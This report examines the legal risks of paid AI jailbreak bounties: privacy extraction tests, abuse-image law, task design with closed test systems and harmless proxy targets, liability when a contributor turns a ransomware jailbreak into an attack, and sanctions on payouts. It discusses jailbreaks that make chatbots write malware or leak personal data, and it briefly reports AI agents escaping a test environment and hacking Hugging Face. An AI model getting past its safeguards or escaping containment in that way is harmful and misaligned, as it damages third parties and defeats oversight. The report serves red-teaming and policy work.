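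A controller also needs a lawful basis for using the data. Consent is suitable for volunteers, but the patient whose diagnosis Saltmarsh extracts has not given it. The organizer would probably rely on legitimate interests, which requires a proper purpose, a need to use the data for that purpose, and a check that the patient's interests do not outweigh that purpose. Finding a leak is a proper purpose, but an organizer that could have learned the same thing from invented records would struggle to show that it needed real ones. Health data and other sensitive categories require an additional justification from a list in the GDPR, which does not include a general interest in better security.

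The case for using real data is stronger when testing whether a model memorized it in training. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. A successful extraction could therefore be evidence that the developer has data protection duties for the model itself. Limiting the test to data about contributors and volunteers would still be safer.

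If the model does output real personal data, Saltmarsh should report the prompt and the kind of information, with names and other details removed, and delete the original once the organizer has what it needs to investigate. The GDPR sets no fixed deadline for deletion, but controllers may keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose requires. Controllers that obtain someone's data from another source must also normally tell that person within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A false statement about a real person is personal data too. An organizer that looks up the person's medical history to check an answer makes the intrusion worse.

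A controller that learns of a personal data breach has 72 hours to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. When a developer runs its own bounty, a report from Saltmarsh could start the 72 hours. If an outside organizer runs it, the developer may not learn of the leak until the organizer reports it. 0DIN normally contacts the developer only after agreeing terms with the contributor. If a leak contains real people's data, the organizer should alert the developer at once and settle the reward afterwards.

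Regulators can fine a controller that was merely negligent. The UK also has a criminal offense of knowingly or recklessly obtaining or disclosing personal data without the controller's consent, or procuring its disclosure to someone else. A developer that organizes a bounty can consent to tests on the data it controls, but an outside organizer can't give that consent and would need a defense, such as that the disclosure was justified in the public interest.

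Section 58A of the UK's Terrorism Act, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Offences relating to information about members of armed forces etc*, makes it an offense to elicit, or try to elicit, information about soldiers, intelligence staff or police officers if the information could help a terrorist. The accused can again plead a reasonable excuse. A contributor who asks a chatbot for a named police officer's home address might commit this offense even if the chatbot refuses.

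The United States has no single equivalent of the GDPR. Federal identity-theft law covers anyone who possesses or transfers another person's identifying information without lawful authority and intends to commit or assist another crime. Federal health privacy rules bind hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not an unconnected hobbyist. Many state laws require companies to notify people of certain breaches. A US contributor acting in good faith therefore faces less criminal risk, although the person whose diagnosis leaked loses just as much privacy.

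### Sexual images of children

No public bounty should ask for sexual images of children. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess such images of real children, with no general exception for research. A narrow defense covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement, without letting anyone other than law enforcement see them. A contributor who sent one to an organizer as proof would lose this defense.

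According to Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, the First Amendment protects private possession at home of AI-generated child abuse images that depict no real person and never leave the house, under the Seventh Circuit's August 2026 decision in *United States v. Anderegg*. Prosecutors had accused the defendant of making abuse images with an AI image generator, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The lower court had dismissed only the possession charge.

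A bounty cannot rely on this ruling, because contributors would have to send images outside the home and the appeal did not concern the charges of producing and distributing. Contributors also cannot be sure that a realistic face does not belong to a real child. The protection may not last. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

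In the UK, it is already illegal to create, possess or distribute AI-generated sexual images of children, according to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Home Office minister Lord Hanson acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the law blocked companies from testing whether AI could produce such images, or exposed them to significant legal risk.

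Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this problem. It lets the government make regulations that give a defense to people whom a minister has authorized to test technology. The regulations can impose conditions and fees, and make it a crime to break the conditions. The defense can extend to offenses involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults, but not to those involving weapons or malware. The government plans to choose AI companies and child safety organizations as testers, according to *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability* (2025) by the IWF, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet.

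The power to make these regulations has been in force since June 29, 2026, but the government does not appear to have used it yet. The new scheme protects nobody until the government makes the regulations. Even then, a minister is very unlikely to authorize a crowd of unidentified contributors.

Asking contributors for only the prompt might not avoid the problem. The Act also creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted for creating sexual images of children, and it defines "thing" to include electronic information. A jailbreak for an image generator could qualify. The offense was not yet in force in August 2026, and the government says it is aimed at offenders who optimize models to produce abuse images. Someone who acted to prevent crime would have a defense, but would have to prove it.

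UK law also restricts requests for fake intimate images of adults. The testing scheme's list of offenses includes asking someone to create such an image, and since June 29 it has been an offense in England and Wales to make or supply a tool for creating them. A bounty that invited people to generate fake nude images of a celebrity could cause legal trouble before anyone submitted a picture. The bounty's rules should exclude all such images and tell contributors that if one appears by accident, they should stop, report it to the proper authority and never attach it to a submission.

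### Task design

Organizers can reduce many of these risks by fixing the test questions in advance, as OpenAI did with its five biosafety questions. Experts and lawyers can then check the likely answers before anyone tries to get them. Organizers can choose questions that a safeguard should block but whose answers are already public or would be of little use alone. They should not offer a bonus for going beyond these questions.

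An organizer can also exclude whole subjects. 0DIN's June 2026 scope page excluded bypasses concerning illicit substances for the Claude models it listed, and copyright violations for several other companies' models. An organizer could likewise exclude nuclear weapons design and sexual images. It should state the exclusions in the task itself, so that contributors see them before starting.

Another option is to replace the dangerous output with a harmless one. An organizer that controls a model's filter can set up a copy that blocks recipes for a certain cheese, then pay people who get the recipe anyway. Sharing the recipe doesn't require an export license. However, a trick that works for cheese might fail for a pathogen, especially if the model itself has also been trained to refuse weapons questions. A few vetted testers can try the winning methods on the dangerous subject.

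For privacy tests, the organizer can plant records of invented people in a database that the model can read. Each record should contain a unique code that an automated grader can recognize. The records are not personal data as long as they match no real person, which removes most of the GDPR problem with the data contributors try to extract. The organizer should still tell contributors to stop if the model reveals something about a real person.

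Contributors can also submit a prompt without the model's answer. The organizer then runs the prompt, several times if necessary, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt. This way, Saltmarsh does not distribute weapons instructions or send malware across a border. But Saltmarsh has already seen the answer, which can be an offense under UK terrorism law.

Running the test inside the organizer's own system can solve this too. The contributor types a prompt, an automated grader checks the answer, and the contributor learns only whether the attempt passed. This would make it harder for contributors to improve their attempts or challenge a wrong decision, so the organizer should offer a review by authorized staff. The organizer still has the dangerous output, so it must limit who can see it and set a date for deleting it. If the output might contain controlled technology, the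 limits must also cover foreign employees.

### Redesigning a ransomware bounty

Suppose an organizer wants to offer $5,000 to anyone who can make a chatbot it develops write working ransomware. In the first draft of the task, the organizer asks for more than it needs.

| Part of the task | First draft | Revised task |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Working ransomware | A harmless program that leaves a marker in a practice folder |
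| Place | The public chatbot and the contributor's computer | A closed test system run by the organizer |
| What the contributor sees | The complete code | Whether the attempt succeeded |
| What the contributor submits | The code, the chat and a video of files being locked | The prompt and a session number |
| What the organizer keeps | Everything, with no end date | The prompt, the result and a short description; the code only until staff have checked it |

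The organizer first decides what it wants to learn, which is whether someone can get around the safeguard against destructive code. It already knows what ransomware does, so it chooses a harmless program as the target and adjusts a copy of the safeguard to block requests for it. Before opening the bounty, it confirms that ordinary requests fail, because otherwise contributors could win without finding a fault.

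Next, it moves the work into a closed system. The model's code goes straight to a test machine with no internet connection and nothing valuable on it. A grader checks for the marker and tells the contributor the result. Saltmarsh no longer has to run suspicious code at home, and a mistake cannot lock a stranger's files.

The organizer then changes the submission form so that Saltmarsh enters the prompt and the session number but can't attach files. The organizer can find the attempt in its own logs, so it doesn't need a video. Because neither Saltmarsh nor the organizer sends malware to the other, the export rules on intrusion software and the UK offense of supplying hacking tools are much less of a concern.

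Two authorized employees test each winning prompt in the closed system with a request for destructive code, to learn whether it also works for real malware. They stop once they have confirmed the fault, and they delete the code after the fault is fixed. This test keeps the bounty from going to prompts that work only for harmless programs. It still exposes people to malware, but only two known employees rather than every contributor.

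Finally, the organizer requires contributors to stop if the model unexpectedly reveals a real password or a flaw in another company's product. They must report the session without copying or trying out what appeared, so that staff can warn whoever is responsible.

Saltmarsh could still use a successful prompt to ask the public chatbot for real ransomware. The organizer can make this less likely by fixing the public model before announcing the result, but Saltmarsh would still know the prompt.

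## Who is liable if a paid contributor causes harm

Suppose an organizer pays a $5,000 bounty to someone it knows only as Saltmarsh for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write working ransomware. A month later, Saltmarsh uses the ransomware to lock the patient records of a dental clinic in California and demands money. Alternatively, Saltmarsh sells the method to a criminal who attacks the clinic. Either way, the clinic has to close for a week. To recover its losses, it could sue Saltmarsh, the organizer, the platform that hosted the bounty, the sponsor that funded it or the developer of the model.

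As of early December 2026, no one seems to have been prosecuted or sued over harm done by a contributor to a paid AI bounty, although a private settlement might never become public. Any answer therefore has to be inferred from cases in other fields, including conventional bug bounties, social media and a radio contest. Those cases suggest that the organizer is unlikely to have committed a crime unless it knew what the contributor planned, but that a negligence claim against it is harder to rule out.

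### The contributor

The bounty gives Saltmarsh no legal defense for attacking the clinic, which is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act also lets victims sue for many kinds of loss.

A reward can increase a contributor's criminal liability. Accessing a computer without authorization to obtain information is usually a misdemeanor for a first offense, but it is a felony with a maximum sentence of five years if done for private financial gain. A contributor who broke into another company's server to demonstrate a winning jailbreak could face a felony charge because of the prize.

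If Saltmarsh only sold the method, prosecutors could charge Saltmarsh with helping the buyer's attack, but they would also have to prove that Saltmarsh knew what the buyer planned and meant to help. A sale to a stranger who gave no reason for wanting the method would be harder to prosecute, even if it broke the bounty's secrecy rules.

The clinic can sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and ask the court to order the organizer to hand over its records. If those records contain only a handle and a cryptocurrency address, the clinic has a stronger reason to pursue the companies involved.

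### Encouraging or helping a crime

Solicitation means trying to persuade someone to commit a crime, intending that they commit it. The general federal offense covers only felonies that involve physical force against people or property, which probably excludes ransomware. California has a separate offense of soliciting computer crimes. Both offenses require that intent, and the organizer asked Saltmarsh for a jailbreak and a report, not an attack on a clinic.

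Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime and an intention to carry it out. Under the general federal statute, at least one conspirator must also take a step toward the crime. The organizer's agreement with Saltmarsh was for a lawful test. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat suppliers of sugar and yeast as conspirators merely because they knew their customers used these goods to make illegal liquor. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had pushed large, discounted quantities of morphine on a doctor for years. The Court treated the company's continued encouragement of a customer who was obviously breaking the law as evidence of a shared purpose.

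The reward in Saltmarsh's case shows that the organizer encouraged the search for a jailbreak, but not that the organizer wanted anyone to use it against a clinic. If the bounty had offered a bonus for proof of damage to a real company, the organizer would have been paying for the crime itself.

Someone can also be guilty of another person's crime by aiding and abetting it. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) summarizes the Supreme Court as requiring an affirmative act "with the intent of facilitating the offense's commission". An organizer that expected Saltmarsh to keep the method secret had no such intent.

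UK law is broader in that it can apply to someone who doesn't want a crime to happen. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person can commit an offense by doing something capable of helping a crime while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will help. Suspecting that a contributor might misuse a finding is not the same as believing that one will, and the Act has a defense for people who acted reasonably.

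### Civil claims for helping

The Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) is the main recent US authority on civil liability for helping a wrongdoer. The family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding the Islamic State, which had used their services to recruit and raise money. The Court unanimously rejected the claim.

A plaintiff suing for aiding and abetting must show that the person the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. The defendant must also have been generally aware of playing a role in illegal or harmful activity, and must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weak evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other. This test comes from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which an appeals court held a woman liable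 for a killing by her partner, a burglar, because she had knowingly helped run his burglary business for years. The court listed six factors for deciding whether help was substantial.

| Factor | The organizer's position |
|---|---|
| Nature of the act | A ransomware attack, for which a working jailbreak is directly useful |
| Amount of help | A prize and perhaps feedback on failed attempts; more if the organizer supplied an unguarded model |
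| Presence at the time | None |
| Relationship with the wrongdoer | Closer than a social media company's with an ordinary user, but much more distant than a business partner's |
| State of mind | Expected a confidential report; very different if it knew about the planned attack |
| Duration | A single bounty that ended before the attack |

The organizer looks more involved than the social media companies did. The companies offered a general service and failed to remove some of the people who abused it, whereas the organizer set Saltmarsh a task and paid for the result. The plaintiffs in *Taamneh* also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with the Islamic State but didn't say how much, while the clinic could state the exact amount the organizer paid Saltmarsh. The clinic would still struggle to show that the organizer knowingly helped with the attack.

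*Taamneh* interpreted a federal terrorism statute, and the clinic would probably sue under state law. State courts don't have to follow the decision, although many use a similar test. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press suggests in *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* that the ruling could influence other cases where a statute doesn't define "aiding and abetting".

A 2026 copyright case also favors organizers, but less clearly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that an internet provider was not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knew were copying music illegally. The provider would have had to induce the copying or offer a service tailored to it. A bounty organizer does induce people to find jailbreaks, but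 a victim would have to show that the organizer induced the attack.

### Paying after the crime

A payer can also get into trouble by covering up a crime. In October 2016, hackers used login keys from Uber's private code to download the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, and his colleagues found the hackers and got them to sign a secrecy agreement that described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty. Uber paid them $100,000 in Bitcoin, as recounted in Baker Botts' *Ninth Circuit Upholds Conviction of Former Uber Security Chief Joseph Sullivan*. The hackers first signed with pseudonyms, then with their real names after Uber investigated them.

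The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's data security at the time, and nobody at Uber told it about the theft. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and of misprision, the crime of knowingly concealing a felony from the authorities. The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026. One of the hackers had pleaded guilty in 2019, despite the bounty payment.

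Sullivan argued that the agreement retroactively authorized the hackers' access. The Ninth Circuit answered that authorization depends on whether the hackers had permission when they entered the system. It left open whether a bounty program can give researchers permission in advance. Prosecutors pointed out that Uber had raised its maximum reward from $10,000 to make the payment. Sullivan's lawyer replied that "there is no bug bounty purity test", Courthouse News reported.

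The Security Innovation Network, a cybersecurity group, warned that the ruling could discourage companies and honest hackers from disclosing flaws (Dinzeo, 2025, *How a 'one-off' case could upend the CFAA*). The Ninth Circuit thought Sullivan's theory would be worse for bounties, because a company that could grant permission afterwards could also withdraw it from an honest researcher. The court's argument is convincing for a bounty with clear rules that contributors can read before they start. A researcher who finds a flaw before any program covers it has more reason to worry.

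If the organizer learned of the attack on the clinic before paying Saltmarsh and then offered an extra $5,000 for silence, it would risk the same misprision charge as Sullivan. Merely failing to report a crime isn't misprision, but hiding evidence or writing a false account of what happened could be. The organizer should suspend the payment, keep its records and talk to a lawyer before negotiating with Saltmarsh. It should not use a secrecy agreement to keep anyone from telling the police.

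### Choosing not to learn names

Never asking who contributors are may not protect an organizer from the accusation that it knew what they planned. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court borrowed the doctrine of willful blindness from criminal law. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court treated the company as if it had known about the rival's patent.

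Willful blindness requires that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough. For most of the clinic's possible claims, the important fact is that Saltmarsh planned an attack. The organizer would not have learned this by checking a passport. It probably knew that a few contributors might be criminals, but that is far from believing that Saltmarsh was very likely one of them.

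The answer changes if the organizer had a specific warning. Suppose another contributor sends a report, with convincing evidence, that Saltmarsh belongs to a ransomware gang. If the manager believes the report but tells staff not to open it, and cancels an identity check to avoid confirming it, a court could treat the organizer as knowing about the gang. Prosecutors would still need to prove that there was an agreement, for a conspiracy charge, or that the organizer intended to help, for a charge of aiding and abetting. A jury could infer intent from the organizer's decision to pay anyway.

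Not asking for names can cause an organizer more trouble where liability doesn't depend on what the organizer knew. Sanctions law can penalize an organizer for paying a prohibited person by mistake. In a negligence case, the clinic could point out that 0DIN and OpenAI both collect names and argue that a careful organizer would have done the same. The clinic would also have to explain how asking for a name would have prevented the attack. It could argue that Saltmarsh had a public record of extortion or would not have dared to attack after showing a passport.

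### Negligence

To win a negligence case, the clinic would have to prove that the organizer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss that the law compensates. The clinic would not have to prove that the organizer knew about the attack.

The most useful precedent on contests is the California Supreme Court's *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975). A radio station with many teenage listeners offered a prize to the first person to find a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers chasing him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The court upheld a verdict against the station, holding that it should have foreseen reckless driving and that the teenagers' own negligence did not excuse the station.

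Some jailbreak bounties create similar pressure by paying only the first winner. But the teenagers caused the crash while trying to win, and the station had made a race on public roads part of the contest. Saltmarsh attacked the clinic after winning, to make money separately. The precedent would fit better if a contributor damaged a hospital's computers while rushing to test malware before the bounty's deadline.

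Courts are generally less willing to hold someone responsible for another person's deliberate crime than for an accident, but they may if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The clinic would argue that criminal use is the obvious danger of giving working ransomware to a stranger. This argument is stronger if the organizer let Saltmarsh download the code when a harmless test program would have worked as well, and weaker if the organizer used a closed test system and fixed the public model before announcing the result.

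The clinic must also show that the attack would not have happened without the bounty. If Saltmarsh already had the jailbreak when the bounty opened, or could have bought equally good ransomware elsewhere, the attack might have happened anyway. If Saltmarsh developed the jailbreak over weeks using the organizer's feedback, the link to the bounty is easier to prove.

The type of loss may be an even bigger obstacle. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not sue for negligence over purely financial losses from a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The clinic's lost income may fall under the same rule unless a court treats the locked files as damaged property. If the attack physically injured a patient, for example by delaying urgent treatment, the patient would not have this problem.

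### Agents and independent contractors

Employers are usually liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful, but people who hire independent contractors are usually not liable for harm the contractors cause. Courts tell employees from contractors mainly by whether the hirer has the right to control how the person does the work. Saltmarsh decides when to work, what to try and whether to submit anything, so a court would probably not treat Saltmarsh as the organizer's employee or agent.

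Huntr, an AI security bounty program run by Palo Alto Networks, tries to settle contributors' legal status by contract. Its *Participation Terms* describe them as neither employees nor contractors in one clause, but as independent contractors and not agents in another. Courts can look past such labels. An organizer that set contributors' hours, dictated their methods and paid them regular wages would look more like an employer.

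Even if Saltmarsh were an employee, a private ransomware attack would probably fall outside the job. The organizer could still be liable for its own conduct, such as choosing a contributor with a known history of extortion. If the organizer told Saltmarsh to try the malware on the clinic, it would not avoid liability by calling Saltmarsh a contractor.

### The platform, the sponsor and the developer

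A platform that only hosts the bounty and passes on the money is less exposed to liability than the organizer, because it neither chose the task nor gave Saltmarsh access to the model. Its exposure could be greater if it had promised the organizer vetted contributors and then let in someone it had banned for extortion.

A sponsor that only provides prize money is even less directly involved in the attack. Its risk of liability grows if it helps choose the task, sees the submissions or has authority to stop the contest. The developers that sponsor Gray Swan's contests may do some of these things, and they have separate duties as makers of the models.

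The clinic might claim that the developer negligently released a model that would write ransomware. It could not bring this claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which does not allow suits for negligent software design. Under state law, the developer could argue that Saltmarsh chose to commit a crime. That argument would be weaker if the developer had received the winning report and left the same jailbreak working for months. An outside organizer that delayed sending the report to the developer could face a similar accusation.

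Two recent lawsuits may clarify when developers are responsible, but neither involves a bounty. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A nonprofit sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California's attorney general sued in November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI says the nonprofit's suit has no merit.

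The nonprofit relies partly on a California law that took effect in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It would matter less in the clinic's case, because the developer would blame Saltmarsh instead of the model.

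Legislators may change these rules. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses it. In the European Union, member states must apply a new product liability directive to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product and does not require claimants to prove carelessness. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability for a defect just because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for data used professionally, so the directive would help an injured patient in Europe more than a clinic.

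### Terms that put the risk on contributors

Organizers often try to shift these risks to contributors. Before the October 2026 relaunch of its Arena, Gray Swan made winners responsible for all taxes and for checking that they could legally accept a prize. Entrants also agreed that the company would not be liable to them for any damages related to the contest. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* for another AI prize contest contain the same wording on taxes and legality.

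These clauses may help Gray Swan in a dispute with Saltmarsh, but the clinic never agreed to them. The same is true of Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), which make users responsible for their prompts and the resulting answers "as between you and us". A private contract also cannot cancel a payer's duties to the government. For example, US payers must report many prizes to the tax authorities and withhold 24 percent if a recipient who is subject to the reporting rules gives no taxpayer number. A payer that fails to withhold can itself owe the money.

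Huntr goes further by requiring an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. Contributors must defend Palo Alto Networks against claims connected with their breach of any law and pay the company's costs, including legal fees. If the clinic won a case against the company, the company could ask Saltmarsh to reimburse it but would still have to pay the clinic. California law, which governs Huntr's terms, also prevents companies from using a contract to avoid responsibility for their own fraud, deliberate harm or violations of law.

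An organizer cannot easily collect on an indemnity from someone it knows only by a handle. Huntr has winners verify their identity with Stripe before they receive a first prize, so it would know whom to sue. But a contributor who won $5,000 may be unable to compensate a clinic for a week of lost business, and may live in a country where a US judgment is hard to enforce. The organizer could withhold rewards it still owed, but these would rarely cover much of the loss.

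A broad indemnity can also deter careful contributors more than people who plan to disappear, who have little reason to care about it. Huntr limits its own liability to contributors in most cases but does not cap what they might owe under the indemnity, and a careful hobbyist might decide that a small prize isn't worth that risk. Insurance that covers contributors' misconduct would give an organizer more protection, as would indemnities from the platform, sponsor and developer, which are companies it can find and which may have the money to pay.

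## Avoiding payments to people under sanctions

An organizer can break US sanctions law just by paying Saltmarsh, even if the finding is excellent and Saltmarsh never misuses it. Economic sanctions are government restrictions on dealings with particular people, companies, governments or places. In the United States, the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most of them.

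No general sanctions rule requires a bounty organizer to ask for a name. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), the basic requirement is to avoid violating sanctions, and each organization can decide how to do that. An organizer may therefore pay an anonymous person, but it takes the risk that sanctions prohibit the payment.

US sanctions bind American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone in the United States, and companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. Most of the organizers, platforms and payment companies behind AI bounties must therefore comply.

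### People and places that are off limits

OFAC's main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, has thousands of names, including those of terrorists, drug traffickers and hackers. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to anyone on the list, and generally may not deal with them. Some blocked persons are not on the list, because OFAC does not name every member or agency of a government under sanctions.

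The United States also has broad embargoes on Cuba, Iran, North Korea and, in Ukraine, Crimea and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics. Paying an ordinary resident of these places can be prohibited even if the person isn't on any sanctions list. For example, an American company generally can't pay a bounty to a student in Tehran, even one with no connection to the government, unless an exemption applies or OFAC gives permission.

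If Saltmarsh asks for payment through a company, the organizer must also consider who owns it. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. If one blocked person owns 30 percent of Saltmarsh's consulting firm and another owns 25 percent, the organizer can't pay the firm, even though the firm itself isn't on a sanctions list.

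A smaller share doesn't rule out a violation. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* (2026) describes March 2026 guidance in which OFAC told companies to look past formal ownership to who really controls or benefits from property. In one example, the investment company IPI Partners had legal advice and written assurances that an investor was not under sanctions, but it paid $11.5 million to settle because its executives knew that the money came from a sanctioned Russian businessman. An organizer should likewise be suspicious if Saltmarsh fails a sanctions check and then asks for the payment to go to a cousin.

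As with export controls, a payer can owe a civil penalty for an innocent mistake (strict liability), but a criminal conviction requires a willful violation. Since June 2022, the UK's sanctions office has also been able to fine payers without showing that they knew or had reasonable cause to suspect that they were breaking financial sanctions. UK prosecutors still have to show one or the other.

EU sanctions regulations generally protect a payer that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules. If Saltmarsh deceives a German organizer with a convincing fake passport, the organizer probably has a defense. An American organizer in the same position could only ask for leniency. It is less clear how an EU regulator would treat an organizer that deliberately collected no information. The EU and the US also restrict payments to different places. For example,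 the EU has no embargo on Cuba, and it prohibits EU companies from complying with some of the American sanctions against Cuba.

### Blocking and rejecting a payment

When an organizer discovers that it can't pay a contributor, it has to determine whether to block or reject the payment. If Saltmarsh is a blocked person and the organizer already owes Saltmarsh $25,000, it must block the money by putting it in a separate, interest-bearing account in the United States. The money still belongs to Saltmarsh, but nobody can move it without OFAC's permission. The organizer can't cancel the reward and return the money to its own budget.

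If Saltmarsh is an ordinary resident of North Korea and no blocked person has an interest in the payment, the organizer rejects the payment, meaning it refuses to pay but does not have to freeze anything. Cuba is an exception among the embargoed countries because the sanctions on Cuba also freeze the property of many Cuban nationals.

The organizer must report either step to OFAC within ten business days. eCFR's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (1997), from the government's online edition of federal rules, applies this duty to any American person or company, not only banks, and counts buying services as a transaction. An organizer that holds blocked money must also report it every year by September 30. It must keep records of transactions covered by sanctions for ten years, and records of blocked money for ten years after the money is released. The penalty for a late report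 can exceed $7,000.

An organizer that checks contributors before they start usually avoids holding money for someone it can't pay. It should check again just before payment, since OFAC may have added names in the meantime. If Saltmarsh's legal name matches one on the list, the organizer should first compare other details, such as date of birth, because many people share names with someone under sanctions.

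An organizer with a strong reason to make a payment that sanctions prohibit can apply to OFAC for a specific license, which permits a particular transaction. OFAC decides these applications case by case, so the organizer shouldn't promise the money before it has the license.

### Two companies that sent rewards to embargoed places

OFAC does not appear to have announced a penalty against an AI bounty. The closest precedents concern companies that distributed gift cards and prepaid cards for other businesses, which used the cards to reward customers and employees. Like a bounty platform, each company delivered rewards that other businesses funded to a large number of individuals.

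Tango Card, based in Seattle, emailed rewards to people whose addresses its clients had supplied. OFAC (2022) found that over five years the company had sent 27,720 cards, worth $386,828.65, to people whose email or internet addresses were associated with Cuba, Iran, Syria, North Korea or Crimea. Tango Card had screened its clients against sanctions lists, but not the recipients. It learned of the problem in 2021, after a client noticed email addresses ending in the country codes of embargoed places.

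A bounty platform would make the same mistake if it vetted the companies that post bounties but not the contributors who collect the money. OFAC also warned that requiring customers by contract to obey sanctions rules can reduce the risk but does not replace other controls. A platform should therefore not rely only on an organizer's promise to exclude people in Iran, or on a checkbox that Saltmarsh ticks.

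DaVinci Payments, an Illinois company, required recipients to enter their names and addresses, rejected addresses in embargoed places, and screened everyone against sanctions lists. But OFAC (2023) found 12,391 redemptions by people who seemed to be in Iran, Syria, Cuba or Crimea. In all but 13 cases, the evidence was an IP address, which identifies an internet connection and often shows roughly where it is. In the other 13, the evidence was an email address with a country ending associated with one of those places.

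DaVinci had this information but did not use it. A bounty that only asks contributors to choose a country from a menu has the same weakness, because someone in Iran can choose Turkey.

Both companies reported their own violations to OFAC, which classified both cases as non-egregious, its category for less serious conduct. For self-reported, non-egregious cases, OFAC starts with a base penalty of half the value of the transactions, then adjusts it for the company's conduct.

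| | Tango Card | DaVinci |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 27,720 | 12,391 |
| Total value | $386,828.65 | $549,134.89 |
| Average reward | About $14 | About $44 |
| Base penalty | $193,414.33 | $274,950 |
| Reduction from the base | 40 percent | 25 percent |
| Settlement | $116,048.60 | $206,213 |

daVinci's base penalty was about $380 more than half the value of the transactions at issue, and OFAC did not explain the difference. OFAC gave both companies credit for a clean record, better controls and cooperation. Tango Card paid 30 cents for every dollar it had sent to embargoed places, and daVinci paid about 38 cents.

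The maximum penalties were about $9.2 billion for Tango Card and $4.4 billion for daVinci, because every card counted as a separate violation. The settlements suggest that OFAC doesn't seek ruinous penalties against companies that send many small rewards by mistake, then find and report the problem, but neither company had chosen to know nothing about its recipients.

### The penalty for one $25,000 bounty

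Suppose an American organizer pays Saltmarsh $25,000 and later learns that Saltmarsh lives in Iran. Most US sanctions, including those on Iran, depend on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The maximum civil penalty under that act is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set the $377,700 figure, which still applies because the government skipped the usual increase for 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains. Twice the bounty is $50,000, so the maximum for this payment is $377,700.

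OFAC uses the maximum penalty as its starting point only in egregious cases, which usually involve willful or reckless conduct. In other cases, if the company did not report its own violation, OFAC takes the starting amount from a schedule. For a transaction worth at least $25,000 but less than $50,000, that amount is $50,000.

| Base penalty for a $25,000 payment | Organizer discloses it | OFAC learns of it another way |
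|---|---|---|
| Non-egregious case | $12,500 | $50,000 |
| Egregious case | $188,850 | $377,700 |

For a first violation, OFAC generally reduces the base penalty by up to 25 percent. A full reduction would leave $9,375 if the organizer disclosed an ordinary mistake, or $37,500 if it did not. An organizer that did not disclose the violation but cooperated substantially can generally expect a reduction of 25 to 40 percent for cooperating. OFAC can also send a warning letter instead of imposing a penalty, which seems realistic for an organizer that screened contributors properly and made one mistake.

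Under the schedule, a bounty of $24,999 would have had a base penalty of $25,000 without disclosure, instead of $50,000. If the organizer had paid the $25,000 as 25 awards of $1,000 for partial results, each award would have had a base penalty of $10,000, for a total of $250,000. With disclosure, the total would still have been half the money paid, or $12,500. An organizer that pays many small rewards therefore has an especially strong reason to look for its own mistakes.

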